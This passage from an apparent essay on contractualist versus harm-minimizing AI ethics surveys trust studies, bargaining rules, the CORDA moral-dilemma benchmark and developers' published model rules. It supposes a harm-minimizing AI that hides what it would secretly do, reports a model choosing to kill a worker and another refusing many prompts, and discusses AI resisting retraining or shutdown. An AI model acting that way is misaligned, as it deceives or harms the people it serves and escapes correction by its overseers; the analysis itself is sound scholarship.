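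The product rule is also open to a more direct version of the redundancy objection, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log \prod_i \Delta u_i = \sum_i \log \Delta u_i$$

Once the system has discarded arrangements that leave anyone without a gain, choosing the largest product of gains is the same as choosing the largest sum of their logarithms. A utilitarian who thought that each further day of relief matters less to a patient could therefore run the same program, which does not represent anyone's reasons for rejecting an arrangement.

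Still, a utilitarian would have trouble explaining why the program uses this sum. The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so the rule gives enormous importance to someone's first minute of relief. That makes little sense as a measure of welfare, but it makes sense if nobody would sign an agreement that gave her nothing. Bargaining also explains why the baseline matters. However, bargaining explains what self-interested parties would accept, and they may accept terms that one of them could reasonably reject, as the patient who got three doses because of an unfair rule shows.

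The argumentation framework does represent individual reasons, so the objection applies to it differently. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* describes the link between an argument's strength and reasonable rejection as still informal. What the arguments add depends on where the weights come from, as with the hospital system's estimates of objections. If developers take the weights from the hospital's harm table, the framework doesn't add up different people's harms but otherwise relies on the same measure as the harm-minimizing agent. The cigarette example includes no method for deriving the smoker's 3 or the partner's 2.

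## What people and language models do in such cases

Developers could try to find such weights by asking people. Psychologists have asked thousands of participants about cases like Hugo's, but mostly to learn whom people trust, not how strong they think each person's reasons are.

### Trust in people who refuse to sacrifice

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016) that people place more trust in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save several than in someone who would do it. Psychologists call the refusal "deontological" and the sacrifice "utilitarian" or "consequentialist", regardless of the reasoning behind either choice.

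Some of the evidence comes from trust games played for money, in which a player decides how much to hand to a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back. If the player hands over one dollar and it becomes three, she gains only if the partner returns more than one, so the amount she hands over measures her trust. FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, lists one repeat of the research, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and counts it as successful.

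*Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* suggests that deontological intuitions evolved because people who had them were more likely to attract partners. A contractualist can welcome this explanation, since people do have reason to want partners who won't sacrifice them. But a utilitarian can use it to argue that the intuitions are good for people's reputations and are no evidence of what is right or wrong.

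According to a Cornell press release on Newswise, participants favoured people who respected a potential victim's stated wish to live or die, even if that involved killing. Pizarro concluded that people like those who follow moral rules because the rules stress "respecting the wishes and desires of others". The finding counts against the idea that people simply want others to obey a ban on killing. It fits Scanlon's account of why choices matter, but it would also fit a plain rule of doing what people ask.

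People do not always prefer those who refuse to harm one person to save others. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, objected that researchers had used a narrow set of dilemmas, and tested whether features such as non-fatal harm change the result.

Utilitarianism sometimes requires harming one person to help others (*instrumental harm*), and it also requires giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight (*impartial beneficence*). *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) examined the two separately in four studies with 2,086 participants. Participants consistently preferred partners who rejected instrumental harm. They also preferred a friend or spouse who was not strictly impartial, but showed no such preference for a political leader. A hospital system's role is closer to a leader's than to a spouse's, so people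 may object to a harm-minimizing system because it would kill Hugo rather than because it counts every patient equally.

### Trust in machines

People expect machines to minimize harm more than they expect humans to. *Ethics 4.0*, a study of healthcare dilemmas involving robots, describes an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save four from a trolley. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human.

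People don't necessarily trust a machine that meets this expectation. In four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, psychologists compared human and AI moral advisers. According to the University of Kent's summary, participants were more averse to the AI advisers even when the advice was identical, and more so when it was utilitarian. They had more trust in advisers who gave non-utilitarian advice, especially where someone would suffer direct harm. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human.

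People's judgments of robots don't depend only on how many people are rescued either. A Finnish team ran eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue in which doing nothing wasn't an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. This preference seems to fit neither standard. A harm-minimizing robot would rescue the two, and a contractualist robot might too, since Scanlon denies that people who take foolish risks automatically lose their claim to rescue.

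Gil-Buitrago, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus (2026), in *Does Contractualism Shape Trust and Perceived Agency in Social Robots?*, measured how participants perceived robots and humans that followed a utilitarian, deontological or contractualist approach. Participants rated contractualist agents as more reliable, more morally trustworthy and more capable of moral agency than utilitarian ones. The only reported advantage of contractualist agents over deontological ones was in reliability.

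This is the most direct evidence that people like contractualist machines, and it comes from a team that includes two of the designers of Sweepy, the contractualist cleaning robot. People were reacting to the researchers' portrayal of a contractualist agent, so the evidence can't show whether they would feel the same about a system that applied Scanlon's test in a hospital and sometimes let more patients die as a result.

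*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* cites both this study and the 2016 one as evidence that people trust contractualist reasoning more than utilitarian or deontological reasoning. The 2016 study doesn't support that claim, because it compared deontological answers with consequentialist ones and had no contractualist condition.

People's trust in a system is also a poor guide to which standard it follows. If patients avoid a hospital whose AI says it would sacrifice one of them for five others, a harm-minimizing agent has a reason to say that it never would. The more strongly people prefer agents that refuse, the stronger this reason becomes. Its survey answers are therefore weak evidence of what it would do to Hugo in secret.

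### Whether people bargain in their heads

Researchers have also studied how people reach their judgments. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that human morality is organized around agreements for mutual benefit. In their view, people approximate these agreements with the same shortcuts that Levine's later paper recommends for AI systems, such as imagined bargains and general rules.

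One of their examples separates mutual benefit from total benefit. Two people must divide ten tokens, each worth one dollar to the first person and two dollars to the second. If the first person gets $t$ tokens, the sum and product of their gains are

$$t + 2(10-t) = 20 - t \qquad\text{and}\qquad t \times 2(10-t)$$

The sum is largest when $t = 0$ and the product when $t = 5$. Maximin, the rule in Leben's algorithm for cars, gives a third answer if it breaks ties by the next-lowest gain.

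| Rule | Tokens (first, second) | Dollars (first, second) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0, 10 | 0, 20 | 20 |
| Largest product | 5, 5 | 5, 10 | 15 |
| Best outcome for the worse off | 6, 4 | 6, 8 | 14 |

Levine and colleagues think the equal division is probably closest to ordinary intuitions about fairness. They also cite experiments in which people who worked together divided resources much as the product rule predicts and considered the result fair. But in this example, someone who split the tokens in half without thinking about gains would reach the same division.

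An earlier experiment tests an idea closer to Scanlon's. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) described a lake where a new fishing hook is harmless if a few people use it but would wipe out the fish if many did. Participants found it less acceptable for one man to use the hook when many others also wanted to, even though his own use would be harmless either way. An agent that minimized the harm of each act would treat the two situations alike. People seem to consider what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, as Scanlon's test requires. A rule consequentialist would too, however, so the experiment suggests that people judge principles and not only single acts, but it doesn't show whether they care about justification to individuals.

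*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026, and several dispute how much the evidence supports it. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory has trouble with judgments about animals and people not yet born, and that rival theories explain more of the other findings than Levine and colleagues admit. Animals and future people can't take part in a bargain, yet many people think we owe them something. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out that the same method could start from a different assumption about the purpose of morality, such as producing the best consequences overall. If people use shortcuts because thinking takes effort, those shortcuts might approximate what would produce the greatest total benefit just as well as they approximate what people would agree to.

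Others question the mental process the theory describes. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite negotiation research finding that people are too egocentric to simulate a negotiation accurately. According to *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a shortage of computing power may not explain when people switch from one kind of moral thinking to another. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield argue in *The third axis* that the theory starts too late, because people have to find reliable partners before they can make agreements. The studies of trust concern that earlier stage.

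In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest making impartial deliberation central to the theory, then using the modified theory to choose principles for AI systems and guide their reasoning. The change matters because bargaining favours people who lose little by walking away. That is how an old hospital rule left one of two equally sick patients with only three of ten doses. People deliberating impartially could ask whether such a rule was fair. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, noting that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights.

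Both commentators also helped Levine and colleagues write the paper that applied the theory to AI. Its experiment showed that language models could follow an instruction to bargain, but did not show which standard they follow without that instruction.

### CORDA

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten models from seven providers. The dilemmas fall into six groups of fifteen, including trolley cases, medical cases, scarce resources and choices between humans, animals and robots. Some prompts contained only the dilemma, while others added a ranked list of moral rules to follow strictly.

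None of the four rankings is contractualist, and two matter most here. Under *Utility*, the model should minimize harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. This is close to harm minimization, except that no amount of harm to animals can outweigh harm to a person. *Dual-process* puts a fixed rule against direct physical harm to humans above minimizing the number of humans harmed, and repeats the pair for animals and robots. The other two rankings add a rule about harm to the agent itself.

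Singh and colleagues score the model's choices by a weighted average of how well they satisfy each rule:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $M_i$ is the score on rule $i$, from 0 to 1. The lowest rule has a weight of 1, and each higher rule weighs more than all the lower rules combined. In the simplest version, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on.

When the prompt included no ranking, nine of the ten models scored highest on the dual-process ranking, and Singh and colleagues infer that these models put avoiding direct harm above reducing total harm. The inference is weak because, as they warn, scores for different rankings aren't comparable. Suppose that a model pulls the lever in the trolley case, which spares five people out of six, and that pulling it doesn't count as direct physical harm. If the score for minimizing harm is the share of people spared, the model scores 5/6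 ≈ 0.83 on utility and (2 × 1 + 5/6)/3 ≈ 0.94 on dual-process. The model did what a harm-minimizing agent would do, yet it scores higher on the ranking that includes a ban on direct physical harm.

The models' choices under an explicit utility ranking are better evidence. Four of the dilemmas trade one life for five but differ in what the model must do:

| Dilemma | What saves the five | What the models did |
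|---|---|---|
| Switch | pulling a lever | all ten pulled it in over 90% of runs |
| Push | pushing a large person off a footbridge | nine of ten did nothing in over half of runs |
| Lifeboat | throwing someone overboard | compliance collapsed |
| Transplant | killing a healthy patient for organs | most let the five die |

The ranking required the sacrifice in every row. Something other than the ranking therefore determined many of the answers.

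Singh and colleagues also counted how often each model's most likely choice matched the ranking it was given. Models chose wrongly both with and without the ranking in 14.0% (Mistral Small 24B) to 27.4% (Command-R 7B) of cases, which they call "uncorrectable". Medical dilemmas had the highest rate, 31.0%. In another 47.0% to 60.0% of cases, the ranking turned a wrong choice into a right one. Yet adding the ranking raised the models' average scores by only 0.013 to 0.050. These results are hard to reconcile unless most of the corrected choices hardly changed the score.

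"Uncorrectable" also covers different kinds of failure. In one dilemma, a fire threatens a maintenance worker and four prototype robots, and the ranking puts humans first. Command-R 7B chose to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, on the grounds that they could help in future rescues. Aversion to harm can't explain that choice. The model either misunderstood the ranking or reasoned badly from it. By contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to answer 19.0% of all prompts and 28.9% of the medical ones. Singh and colleagues scored these refusals as letting the default outcome happen.

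CORDA attributes the pattern to safety training, in which models learn to avoid outputs that human raters mark as harmful, but it doesn't test this by comparing the same models before and after such training. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), which it cites, made a similar comparison with an earlier generation of models. They found that tuning models to be chatbots can make them favour inaction in moral dilemmas, and that models were inclined to answer "no" however the question was worded.

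The ten models are small or medium-sized, with at most 26 billion parameters, and Singh and colleagues say that frontier models may behave differently. Trolley cases are so common on the internet that a model may be repeating an answer from its training data.

### What a refusal can't show

A model that pulls the lever but leaves the healthy patient alone does what a contractualist agent concerned with security would do. It also does what a fixed rule against direct violence requires, and what a model would do if it had only learned to avoid violent text. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases in which they lead to different answers:

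| Case | Contractualist agent | Fixed ban on killing | Learned avoidance of violent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifeboat will sink with everyone aboard, and all have agreed to draw lots | may throw the loser overboard | refuses | probably refuses |
| A transplant that kills Hugo, described in bland administrative language | refuses | refuses | may comply |
| Ana's drug could spare sixty others a day of pain | treats Ana, on the bilateral reading | gives no answer | gives no answer |

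In the lifeboat, the loser would have drowned anyway, so he has little ground to reject a principle that saves the others. Asking a model to explain its choice would help less, since Command-R 7B's explanation justified the worker's death by appealing to the same priority its choice had violated. A researcher could also use the Scanlonian prompt from *OMIT the Action* and check whether the answers change as Scanlon's test implies. That would show whether a model can apply contractualism when prompted, but not whether it does so unprompted.

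CORDA also leaves out most of the situations in which the two standards differ. Its dilemmas state the consequences of each option, so they don't test small risks spread over many people. Its rules cover harm but not autonomy, which Singh and colleagues list as a later addition, so it has no case like Ruth's, in which a patient refuses treatment. A model that won't push a stranger off a bridge might still force treatment on Ruth, because refusing to push and forcing treatment both look like avoiding a death.

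What people say about a dilemma doesn't always predict what they do, either. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock unless they pressed a button that would shock one other mouse. About 84% pressed it, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. (No mouse received a shock.) A language model could be either more or less likely to act than its answers suggest. A single typed answer has no consequences for the model, while an agent with access to the hospital's oxygen supply reaches its decision after many steps, in a setting that may not look like a moral dilemma.

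### Developers' published rules

Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave. These documents are evidence of what the developers intend, but a model may not act accordingly. CORDA's models, for example, departed from rankings in the prompt itself.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The factors Claude should weigh include the probability of a harm, its severity and the number of people affected, which are the quantities that go into $H$. They also include whether the person consented and whether Claude would be the direct cause, which $H$ leaves out. Under the constitution, if someone decides to do something legal but dangerous to himself, Claude may express concern but should respect the decision. A harm-minimizing agent would respect it only if interfering caused more harm, whereas a contractualist agent could justify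 respecting it with Ruth's reasons for wanting control.

Under the constitution, Claude should also treat a reply as a policy by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. This resembles Scanlon's focus on principles. However, Claude should look for the response that would be best overall, which is closer to how a developer would compare the total harm of different policies for a thousand hospitals. A contractualist would instead look for the person with the strongest objection to each policy.

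A few of Claude's prohibitions, such as the one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, hold regardless of any argument for an exception. They limit what Claude does but don't give it the goal of preventing others from doing the same. They apply even if obeying now means someone will later retrain Claude to break them. This avoids the problem D'Alessandro found in rules like "ensure that you do not kill", which could lead an AI to resist retraining.

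The constitution's position on correction comes close to the principle of abstention. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it may not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect and people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and judgment are good enough to trust. Patients could give the same reason for rejecting private judgment, and so could a developer who only wanted to minimize expected harm.

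OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on authority. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Minimizing harm is one of its general aims, alongside helpfulness and freedom for users, but OpenAI did not make it a goal for the model to pursue on its own. The February 2025 version told the model never to try to benefit humanity directly unless instructed to. A later version from the same year ruled out self-preservation, evading shutdown and enforcing morality as goals of the model's own. A hospital system that followed these rules could not evade shutdown on the grounds that its replacement would save ten fewer patients a year.
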